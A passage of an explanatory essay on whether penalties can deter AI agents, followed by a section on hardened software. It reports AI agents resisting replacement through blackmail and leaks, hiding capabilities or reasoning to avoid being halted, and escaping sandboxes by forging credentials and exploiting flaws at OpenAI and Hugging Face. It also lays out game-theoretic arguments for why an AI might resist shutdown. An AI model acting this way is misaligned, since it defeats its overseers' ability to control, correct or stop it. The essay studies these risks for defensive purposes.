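Defenders can threaten an AI only with the loss of something it values or needs, whereas they can disable it without knowing what it wants. The earlier worked example set the penalty S at zero for a rogue AI as a precaution, but other AI agents may have something to lose. For example, an agent that needs a server to finish its task has something to lose if its operator can take the server away, even if the agent feels nothing.

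### When a threat can deter an agent

A threat can deter an agent only if the agent knows about it, believes it, and has a goal that it would affect. The punishment must also fall on the agent that committed the offense, or on something that agent wants to protect. Finally, the agent must have something it can keep by not committing the offense.

Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents do not value money or personal freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. Threats to an agent's reputation have the same weakness. Many failures also come from incompetence rather than bad motives. A customer service agent that misstates a company's policy because the question is unfamiliar would make the same mistake under threat.

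Arbel and colleagues think punishment can still work, because an agent does not need feelings to avoid things that hinder its goals. An agent tries another tool when one fails and moves its work to the cloud when the local hardware is slow. Almost any long-term goal also requires money, energy and computing power, so a competent agent should avoid actions that would make it lose these resources. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so an agent also has a motive to avoid shutdown.

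For a threat to work, the agent must also recognise that it applies to what the agent is doing. When Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's evaluations, they tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A penalty for hacking real companies has little effect on an agent that has concluded the company is simulated. An agent that suspects it is in a test may also doubt that the penalty is real.

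Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the right agent must bear the punishment. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins care only that at least one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to Betty's offenses, and a court would have to punish both to deter either.

AI agents make this problem worse because they can copy themselves, hand work to other agents and stop running within hours. All the central coordinators that reviewers identified in the Hugging Face attack had stopped running before the company announced the attack. Punishing later copies of the same model would deter an agent only if its goals depend on what happens to those copies. If every copy of a model pursues the same goal, ending one copy's conversation may leave the others no worse off.

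Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), partly because models that try to avoid shutdown are a safety risk. Arbel and colleagues point out that this will help only if the agent's goals belong to the model as a whole. If the goals belong to a single conversation or a group of agents, saving the weights may not preserve what the agent is trying to protect.

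### Why an AI might act early

Shutdown is a weak threat against an AI that expects its developer to shut it down anyway. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in an article by the Existential Risks Observatory, argues that a model whose developer will soon replace it may have to rebel at the first opportunity, even if the odds are poor, because it would gain nothing by waiting until it was sure of winning.

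The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait* lists several reasons an AI might not get a second chance. Further training might change its goal, which would be a disaster by the standards of its current goal. Its developers might also abandon it because a better model has appeared or the board has fired the chief executive.

In the earlier worked example, an attack with no penalty was worth 45 to the agent. Suppose the agent also values staying in operation at 200, and an attack carries a 30 percent chance of it being caught and shut down. If it would otherwise be certain to stay in operation, the attack is worth 45 − 0.3 × 200 = −15, and it holds back. But if there is a 90 percent chance that its developer will replace it anyway, staying in operation is worth only 20 in expectation, and the attack is worth 45 − 0.3 × 20 = 39. With these numbers, the threat stops deterring the agent once its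 chance of otherwise staying in operation falls below 75 percent.

An AI that acts early is also more likely to fail, because it has had less time to gain abilities and resources. Replacing AIs often may therefore make attacks more common but weaker. That would suit a defender with strong locks and backups better than one who relies on threats.

### A simulated town with crime and punishment

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared punishing AI agents with preventing their offenses. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town where earlier researchers had let groups of AI agents live together without enforcing any rules. In the original, a town of ten Grok agents had turned violent and lost every agent within four days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used only Grok agents because they wanted the hardest case.

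Each of their towns also had ten agents, which could move, talk, work, vote and recharge their energy using 39 tools. Four of these tools let agents commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers ran the simulation 79 times across four studies, and each run lasted two or three simulated days.

Under strict prevention, software checked every action before it took effect and refused all four crime tools. No run with this rule had any crime, which the design guaranteed as long as the software worked, since a refused action never reached the town. In the first two studies, the software refused 124 attempts over eight runs. The stability results are more informative. In the second study, strict prevention was the only condition in which the town remained stable in every run. To count as stable, a town had to keep at least half its agents alive, pass a vote on the last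 day and stay within its crime limit.

The agents kept trying to commit crimes after the software refused them. In one run, the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. Such a rule therefore has to cover every harmful action, including rare ones.

Under the sanctions approach, crimes took effect, but victims and witnesses could report them, and the town punished the offender if the report was proven. In one version, the success rate for reports was about the same as the police clear-up rate for similar crimes in the Australian state of New South Wales, from 6.5 percent for arson to 48.6 percent for intimidation. In the other, every action left a digitally signed entry in a shared record, so any accurate report was certain to succeed.

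Sanctions did not reduce crime at first. The second study recorded 267 crimes with ordinary proof and 260 with certain proof, compared with 191 in towns that had no enforcement. But agents had to go to the police station to report a crime, and few did. They reported 16 percent of crimes in one version and 4 percent in the other, so most offenders went unpunished.

In the third study, agents could file reports from anywhere, and the reporting rate rose to about a third. Certain proof now seemed to reduce crime. Agents committed 118 crimes with it and 154 without it, and the count was lower with it in four of five matched pairs of runs. Sanctions still did little to stop the agents that received them. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the same agent committed another crime, with a median delay of one game hour, which is how often each agent took a turn. Seven of the other eight sanctions came just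 before the run ended.

One agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. Its profile contained an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a drawback. The penalty therefore didn't work against Anchor's goal and may have served it.

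Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the benefit of certain proof to the other nine agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107. Results varied so much between runs that this 15 percent drop means little, but the figures don't rule out an effect on Anchor.

The penalty may also have been too small. An offender gained 80 points of influence from an intimidation, which raised its pay, and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected loss was about 69 points, so even an agent that weighed gains against losses would have kept offending. The penalty would have outweighed the gain only if agents had reported more than 38 percent of intimidations. However, when the researchers removed the effects of influence in the second study, crime fell in three pairs of runs and rose in the other three. This suggests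 Anchor's instructions mattered more than the reward.

Reporting was also risky, as offenders in the third study committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations and had one of them cheat while it ran the town. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and used 55 false reports to punish innocent agents. When every organisation checked each action for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions. A threat of punishment can therefore fail because the judge is dishonest, even if offenders care about being punished.

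These results come from a narrow test. Every agent ran on the same Grok model, each condition had only three to five planned runs, and most of the crime came from one agent instructed to cause conflict. The prompts also told agents when proof was certain, so the announcement may have reduced crime more than the proof did. Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed its system of rules. They limited this conflict of interest by registering their plans in advance and publishing their code and data. The agents also could not hack the software that refused their actions, whereas an agent outside a simulation might be able to.

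### When agents do respond to penalties

Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise several other experiments suggesting that AI agents can respond to punishment, though not always by behaving better. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated agents making single decisions committed fewer crimes when they perceived the punishment as more severe. In a 2024 game about giving to others, costly punishment helped groups of agents running one particular model keep cooperating.

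In another study, agents played games in which everyone benefits if everyone contributes to a shared fund. Models trained to reason at length often avoided joining a group that punished freeloaders, while some simpler models joined and cooperated. In a simulated market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court. Punishment may therefore work less well on agents that can opt out of it.

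A threat can also lead an agent to act against the person making it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) that put 16 models in simulated companies. The models sometimes leaked information or resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. Arbel and colleagues add that in one extreme simulation, models with conflicting goals took actions that would foreseeably have killed someone if the situation had been real.

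Deterrence is meant to produce compliance, but an agent facing replacement can also deceive the person in charge, put pressure on them, as in blackmail, or try to escape. If the agent will be replaced however well it behaves, it gains nothing by complying. Schelling's requirement that a threat include an assurance that compliance will avert it therefore applies to AI agents too, at least those that act to preserve themselves.

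Penalties can also lead an AI agent to conceal its misconduct. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experimental work in which penalizing a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. They compare this to what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to the risk of punishment by offending less often or more discreetly instead of stopping. A lower rate of detected offenses may therefore mean that the penalty has worked or that the agent has learned to hide its offenses.

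An AI with good aims can still have a reason to hide how capable it is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they can't tell whether it is misaligned. Suppose a capable AI brings people a benefit of 10 if it is aligned and a loss of 100 if it isn't, and 10 percent of such AIs are misaligned. Running such an AI is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so people halt it.

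Suppose an AI values staying in operation at 100, loses 5 by hiding its abilities, and succeeds in hiding them 80 percent of the time. Hiding is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 to the AI, while honesty is worth 0. An aligned AI has at least as much reason to hide, because it may also value the good it could do for people. If highly capable AIs are rare enough, people will keep running any AI that appears weak. Aligned and misaligned AIs hide equally often in this model, so testing their abilities doesn't help people tell which ones are dangerous.

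The model assumes that AIs value staying in operation and choose strategically, which may not be true of current systems. It still supports penalising misconduct rather than ability, because an AI that can keep running after taking a test honestly has less reason to fail it on purpose.

Retraining an AI may achieve more than threatening it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report replays of the AISI incident, in which agents had invented people to get malicious code accepted. Newer Claude models began the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the model in the original incident. Training changes what a model tends to do, so it doesn't rely on the model weighing a penalty. But it requires control of the model, and nobody would control a rogue AI.

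### Whether to give AI agents something to lose

If an AI agent has nothing to lose, people could try to give it something that can be taken away, but legal scholars disagree about whether this would make AI safer. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), who argue that the law should respond to harm caused by autonomous AI with measures resembling deterrence. Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest that theories about opportunities and controls may suit AI agents better than theories that depend on human emotion or social attachment.

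Kolt warns that giving agents humanlike interests could backfire. An agent that valued its own money might put that money ahead of the interests of the person it works for. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown, which is one of the main ways to stop it misbehaving. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that developers would be building into AI agents the same problem that agency law is meant to solve.

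In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) assume that advanced AIs will have goals of their own, whether or not anyone intends it. They focus on AIs that are at least as capable as people and whose goals partly conflict with ours. Under current law, a company owns its AI and can switch it off or retrain it. If the AI shares 40 percent of the company's goals and a replacement might share 80 percent, the company will want the replacement. The AI can't achieve its goals once it is off, so it has a reason to resist, and the possibility that it will resist gives people another reason to shut it down.

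Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. In the illustration below, which uses made-up payoffs, each cell gives the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
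| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back.

Threatening the AI with legal sanctions would do little to deter it, according to Salib and Goldstein, because it already expects people to turn it off. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and anything the AI gained from it would come at people's expense. A peace agreement wouldn't solve the problem either, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue.

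Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for civil wrongs, as corporations can. Humans could then, for example, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce. Both sides would gain from the trade, and would lose its future benefits if they went to war.

Suppose trade brings each side 0.5 a year, starting immediately, and each year has a 90 percent chance of continuing for another. The expected total is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5, which raises each side's payoff for peace from 3 to 8.

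| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 8, 8 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

With trade, each side now does better by holding back if the other holds back (8 rather than 5), but still does better by attacking if the other attacks (1 rather than 0). Peace is therefore possible but not guaranteed. With these payoffs, each side will hold back only if it sees at least a 25 percent chance that the other will too.

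*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar situation as an assurance game, which has one peaceful and one dangerous equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. In the paper's model, peace stops being an equilibrium once the AI's incentive to confront people passes a threshold. Expecting an imminent human attack strengthens that incentive, so a threat meant to keep an AI peaceful could provoke it.

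Trade also has less effect on an AI with a short future. If the chance of continuing each year is 50 percent instead of 90, trade is worth only 1 in total. Peace then brings 4, less than the 5 from a surprise attack, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. Ord's model awaiting replacement would be in this position. Contract rights would probably do little for it unless it expected to keep running or could leave its earnings to a purpose it cares about.

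The same problem arises if people have nothing useful to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade could remain worthwhile for longer than many expect, even if AIs become better at every task. A highly productive AI might still pay people to do some work so that it could spend its own time on more valuable tasks. They accept that catastrophic conflict could happen despite these rights. The rights would also make legal duties easier to enforce, because an AI that owns property can lose it.

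The disagreement with Kolt depends largely on whether an agent already has lasting goals. If it has none, giving it a desire for money or freedom creates a new danger. If it is already likely to resist shutdown, a bargain could make resistance less attractive. Developers can't yet reliably tell which kind of agent they have, and mistaking either kind for the other could be harmful.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, draws on the economic view that property rights determine who receives the rewards of an activity. Granting property rights to an AI can therefore mean giving it a reward function, the measure of success it tries to increase. On this view, choosing what an AI may own is part of choosing its goals, and is no easier to get right.

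### Property, shutdown and smaller bargains

Stronger rights can make deterrence harder. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that nobody should be able to take them away, much as people have a right to bodily integrity. It aims to make AIs loyal to a social contract that protects them from people and from each other. But if the guarantee were absolute, no court could punish an AI for breaking the contract by seizing its weights or these computing resources.

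*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that AI rights would outlaw switching off a dangerous system. Human rights often conflict with one another, and courts resolve these conflicts by balancing the rights and following fair procedures. A similar process could let people switch off a dangerous AI without letting them switch off any AI at will. The process would have to be fast, and given how quickly the Hugging Face attack spread, a hearing might have to come after the shutdown.

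Developers could also bargain with AIs without any change in the law. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving an AI what it wants if this takes few resources and does no harm. An AI with an unintended desire might then concentrate on useful work, such as safety research that people find hard to check, instead of scheming to get what it wants. The post stresses that developers should first try to avoid creating unintended motivations, ideally by slowing development.

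Such a bargain gives the AI a reason to refrain from misconduct only if the developer can withdraw the benefit afterward. It also works better for modest desires than for unlimited ones, because a developer can provide a particular kind of message every day to an AI that wants it, but an AI that wants as much computing power as possible will always want more than the developer can safely give.

### Companies that AIs would run

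Arbel and colleagues want to use property to influence AIs while keeping a human owner. They call the AI-run company behind their proposed digital certificates an A-corp. It would own the money and computing power its AIs need for their work. If the company harmed someone, a court could order it to pay damages, leaving its AIs with fewer resources to pursue their goals.

The AI manager would therefore have reason to take precautions even if it didn't care about the law. It would check its subordinates, restrict their permissions and share control only with AIs whose goals matched its own. Companies that gave control to the wrong agents would waste their resources or lose them in court, and many would fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave increasingly like single agents with consistent goals.

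This would help solve the problem of Anna and Betty. A court wouldn't need to decide which of 1,000 copies had made a decision, because the penalty would fall on resources they all used. The company would also still exist after individual copies stopped running, so the penalty could still affect something that mattered to the remaining AIs.

Arbel and colleagues argue that legal penalties can influence current models. As evidence, they built an online simulation in which language models change their behavior as the expected payoffs shift. This supports their claim that agents can respond to incentives, but it is weaker evidence about an agent with a strong goal of its own, like Anchor, or one that believes it can escape the court's reach.

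One objection is that an A-corp might behave well for years, build up resources and turn on people once it was strong enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, AIs seeking resources would acquire them in less visible ways, while a court could confiscate an A-corp's assets and dissolve it. Other A-corps that benefited from trade and order would also have a reason to help stop one that turned on people. An AI with a legal way to pursue its goals would gain less by breaking the law.

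But confiscation works only on assets that a court can find and seize. Arbel and colleagues mention that Anna might give her property to Betty to keep it from their victims. An AI planning a crime could similarly weaken the threat beforehand by moving its money abroad or copying itself to machines that the company didn't own.

The human owner of an A-corp could also weaken deterrence by taking all the company's money as dividends and closing it, which would leave the AI with nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of successful companies might choose to pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. The AI would still have to rely on the owner to keep this promise, so an A-corp would deter an AI most reliably when both expected to profit from a long relationship.

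### A rogue AI with much to lose

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that deterrence might not make sense against a powerful rogue AI. The three wrote the paper at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They still see a role for deterrence against states, although AI could make attacks harder to trace and crises harder to control.

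Generous and colleagues think that a highly capable, self-preserving AI outside human control is unlikely to share the incentives that make deterrence work. If it could also copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power, economic sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might no longer affect it.

The word "self-preserving" complicates the argument, because an AI that tries to preserve itself has its own survival to lose. But people might be unable to threaten all its copies, and it might not believe that they would spare it if it surrendered. An AI that expects people to delete it whether it fights or surrenders has the same reason to fight as one that values nothing people can take away.

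In principle, people could offer to store a rogue AI's weights safely if it stopped and revealed where its copies were. This would give it a reason to surrender if it cared about its weights and trusted the offer. But rewarding surrender after an escape might encourage other AIs to escape and negotiate. Offering better terms to an AI that admitted to dangerous goals before doing harm would reduce this problem, though nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would accept.

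Generous and colleagues recommend preparations that would be useful even if no bargain worked. Governments should monitor for rogue AI and study it on a machine with no connection to outside networks. They should also be more careful about publishing their methods for detecting and countering malicious AI, because developers train new models on public text. They should have specialist teams and resources in place before an AI escapes.

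## Hardened software

Hardened software lowers an attack's chance of success, p, whoever the attacker is. Hardening methods differ in how much they lower p and in how well they hold up against an attacker that keeps trying.

### Memory-safe languages and formal verification

Many serious break-ins exploit mistakes in how a program handles memory. Languages such as C and C++ leave programmers to track where each piece of data begins and ends. If they get this wrong, an attacker may be able to read a password stored next to harmless data, or overwrite part of the program with new instructions. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python prevent most of these mistakes by rejecting the faulty code before it runs or by stopping it when it reaches outside its own memory. Google reported in 2024 that memory flaws had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent,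 mainly because its programmers were writing new code in safer languages.

Memory-safe languages don't protect a program where it relies on older C code or where programmers turn off the checks, and they don't prevent other kinds of flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack, one agent got a Hugging Face machine to return a piece of neighbouring memory, which a memory-safe language would have prevented. But the agents were first able to run their own commands on Hugging Face's machines because the software treated text in a dataset file as instructions, a mistake that programmers can make in any language.

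Such mistakes are common. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* attributes roughly 10,000 of the 48,196 vulnerabilities published in 2025 to three old problems that memory safety does not prevent. In two of them, a website or database runs text supplied by an attacker. In the third, a program unpacks stored data without checking it first.

In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas testing can cover only some inputs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers published their proof in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Large operating systems have tens of millions of lines, so engineers usually reserve proofs for small, critical components. AI systems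 that write proofs should reduce the work required.

A proof holds only if its assumptions are true. The seL4 proof, for example, assumed that the processor worked correctly. A proof also covers only what is in the specification, which may leave out something important. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents sent a forged administrator credential to Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to their test machines. The forgery had an invalid signature, but Artifactory returned a genuine credential. Engineers could have ruled out this flaw by proving that the service never issues a credential in exchange for one with an invalid signature. No proof would have helped with the Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, because even a program that works perfectly admits anyone who has the right password.

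### Least privilege and network segmentation

Some flaws will remain, so defenders also limit what an intruder can do after exploiting one. Under the principle of least privilege, people and programs get only the access they need for their jobs. Network segmentation divides a network into parts so that someone who controls a machine in one part can't easily reach the others.

Least privilege worked in one small episode of the July attack. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol took temporary credentials from a Hugging Face machine it had compromised. The credentials let it read information about that machine, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. But an agent on another compromised machine read a secret belonging to Hugging Face's access-management tool, which let it list about 54 destinations across the company's infrastructure and view the contents of one group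 of machines.

OpenAI had a similar weakness because many of its test machines shared one Artifactory credential. The agents used it to set up their message board and later to gain administrator access.

Segmentation fails when a service connects the two sides of a boundary. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent could still reach Artifactory, which had internet access. Agents also got around some of Hugging Face's network barriers by using stolen credentials to enrol an outside machine in the company's private network.

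These measures also make legitimate work harder, so organisations often weaken them. OpenAI had connected its test machines to Artifactory because some tasks needed software packages. A hospital that separates its scanners from its patient records must still give doctors access to the scans.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

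1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which reaches 87 percent after 100 attempts. Halving the chance per attempt to 1 percent would reduce this only to 63 percent. To keep it below 10 percent, the defender would have to cut the chance per attempt to about one in a thousand.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, independent attempts | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
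| 0.1%, independent attempts | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2%, because a proof might rest on a false assumption | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, the attacker needs a kind of flaw that a proof has ruled out. Repeated attempts don't help, because every attempt fails if the proof's assumptions are true, and the first may succeed if one of them is false. But a false assumption would expose every system that relies on the same proof.

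The same software is safer against people who fear punishment than against an agent that doesn't, because those people make fewer attempts. In the earlier example, success was worth 100 to the attacker, so an attempt with a 2 percent chance of success has an expected gain of 2. Suppose each attempt uses computing time worth 0.1 and carries a 1 percent chance of a penalty of 200. The expected result is 2 − 0.1 − 2 = −0.1, so a person who weighs gains against losses never starts. For an agent that doesn't care about the penalty, each attempt is worth 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, and it can keep trying until it succeeds or somebody stops it.

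Real attempts are often not independent, though. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that conventional automated attacks follow the same steps on every machine, so a single patch can stop them all. An agent that adapts after each failure makes attempts that are closer to independent, which weakens this advantage for defenders.

OpenAI's agents showed this kind of adaptation. After the outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the route that agents had used to gain administrator access. On 6 July, three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed. About 35 hours later, agents got through using a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had repaired one flaw in a program that contained several, which helps much less against a persistent attacker than removing the whole class of flaws.

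### More flaws found than fixed

AI has made it much easier to find software flaws. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, in early 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026.

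Public records of software vulnerabilities have grown accordingly. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) cites a count of more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The count comes from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and thinks researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. Another count, in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), was slightly lower, at 97,664.

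Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, previously its record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft credits large language models for the number of discoveries. The November update fixed another 1,093 flaws, bringing the year's total above 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, Microsoft was fixing about 100 a month.

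Large software companies can pay staff to fix flaws in their own products, but open-source projects often depend on a few volunteer maintainers to check each report and write the repair. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic uses AI to search important software for flaws and reports many of them to open-source maintainers. The project's public ledger lists 7,349 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of these findings by VulnCheck, which removed duplicates and withdrawn reports and then counted 217 marked as fixed, 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and 193 not yet reported.

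The actual number of repairs is probably higher. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 of the 5,087 findings reported by 2 November as "patched upstream", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines as a patch that landed after Anthropic sent the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the 629 include repairs by maintainers who never replied, and that only 217 of them have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find in their own products through the project and repair quietly.

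Even the higher number leaves a growing backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted in Coopersmith (2026). By November, the share with a patch had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a patch had risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

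Some of these reports are wrong or trivial. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. Outside security firms have reviewed only 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate findings, and Anthropic says 94.2 percent of those reviewed were valid. Anthropic has also sent thousands of unreviewed reports directly to projects that asked for them, leaving the maintainers to check them.

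Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* identifies the bottleneck as people's capacity to assess flaws, report them, and design and deploy patches. Cornelißen's much smaller scanning project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it has reported. This suggests that maintainers fix flaws more often when the reports are checked first, but the project is too small to show much about how to handle tens of thousands of reports.

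Until a flaw found by one AI is repaired, another AI may be able to find it too. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that the longer findings go unaddressed, the more likely somebody else is to discover them. Of the 442 flaws found by Anthropic that have a public record, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited so far.

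VulnCheck also puts the share of all recorded flaws that attackers exploit at a stable 1.4 percent, but the total number of recorded flaws has doubled. If the share was the same in 2025, the number of exploited flaws would have grown from about 670 to 1,400. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a similar finding from Google that the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100 percent.

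### From patch to installation

A patch protects only the computers that have installed it, and publishing one can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. AI can speed up that comparison. Meanwhile, large organisations often have to test each update before installing it, because a fix to one program can break another. More than 1,400 fixes in one month put a strain on this testing.

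Vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit take a median of 87 days to patch, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Attackers are often much faster. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In the third quarter of 2026, high-severity flaws were exploited within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The same article reports that AI appeared in just 8 percent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked, so attackers apparently did not need it to outpace most patching.

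Defenders have more time by other measurements. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 120 days in 2025. Companies select and date incidents differently, so these figures can't be combined into one timeline. Faster patching would do little about flaws that attackers exploit on or before the day of publication. These made up 23 percent of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026, compared with 29 percent in 2025.

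Even companies with strong security teams leave gaps. On 19 July, AI agents at OpenAI noticed that the machine they were running on had a recently published flaw in Linux, its operating system. They downloaded a public method for exploiting the flaw, adapted it and took full control of the machine.

Utilities and hospitals usually take longer to patch. A water company can't restart its pumps whenever an update arrives, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before changing the software on a scanner. Some of their equipment is so old that its maker no longer supplies updates. Smaller organisations may have no security specialist to decide which patches matter. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in February 2026 researchers found a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers had used Claude and OpenAI's models.

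Defenders can save time by starting with the flaws attackers already use. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs that the US government's cybersecurity agency had added only 217 vulnerabilities to its list of exploited flaws in 2026, out of some 95,000 published. About 44 percent of the listed flaws were in remote-access and management tools or in devices at the edge of a network, which attackers can often reach from the internet. An organisation that can't install every update could patch these first and disconnect old equipment that it can't update.

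This advice depends partly on attackers having limited time. Human hackers concentrate on a few flaws because turning a flaw into a working attack takes skill and effort. If agents make that easy, some of the neglected 98.6 percent of flaws could become useful to attackers. That hadn't happened by July, when a VulnCheck researcher said AI was benefiting vulnerability research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

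### Overlapping controls

OpenAI's main security lesson from July 2026 was that no single control should be treated as fully reliable. It recommends several independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation. The company now runs high-risk AI code inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers. It restricts network access both at the virtual machine and in the wider infrastructure, so an agent that breaks the first restriction should still face the second. OpenAI is also developing AI agents to regularly attack its own systems, because a configuration change can reopen a gap that engineers had closed.

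Layered defenses help more when the attacker can't save its progress. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting past each of three independent controls. If it has to start again after every failure, it gets past all three in about 1 of every 1,000 attempts. If it can keep its position after each success, it needs about 10 tries per control, or 30 in total. The events of July were closer to the second case, because agents posted stolen credentials and working techniques on their message board for others to use. Layers therefore work best when defenders also remove intruders and replace stolen credentials, so that the attacker has to start again.

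The controls must also fail for different reasons. If one administrator account can switch off both network layers, an attacker who steals that account can disable both. OpenAI therefore wants to prevent compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

Several security specialists think such measures can manage the threat from AI agents. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the break-ins seriously but objects to people using them to argue that AI will "hack everything" and kill everyone. He wants businesses and open-source maintainers to focus on further hardening. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, recommends limiting agents' permissions and monitoring their activity. He accepts that this will reduce capability and speed somewhat, as security measures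 usually do.

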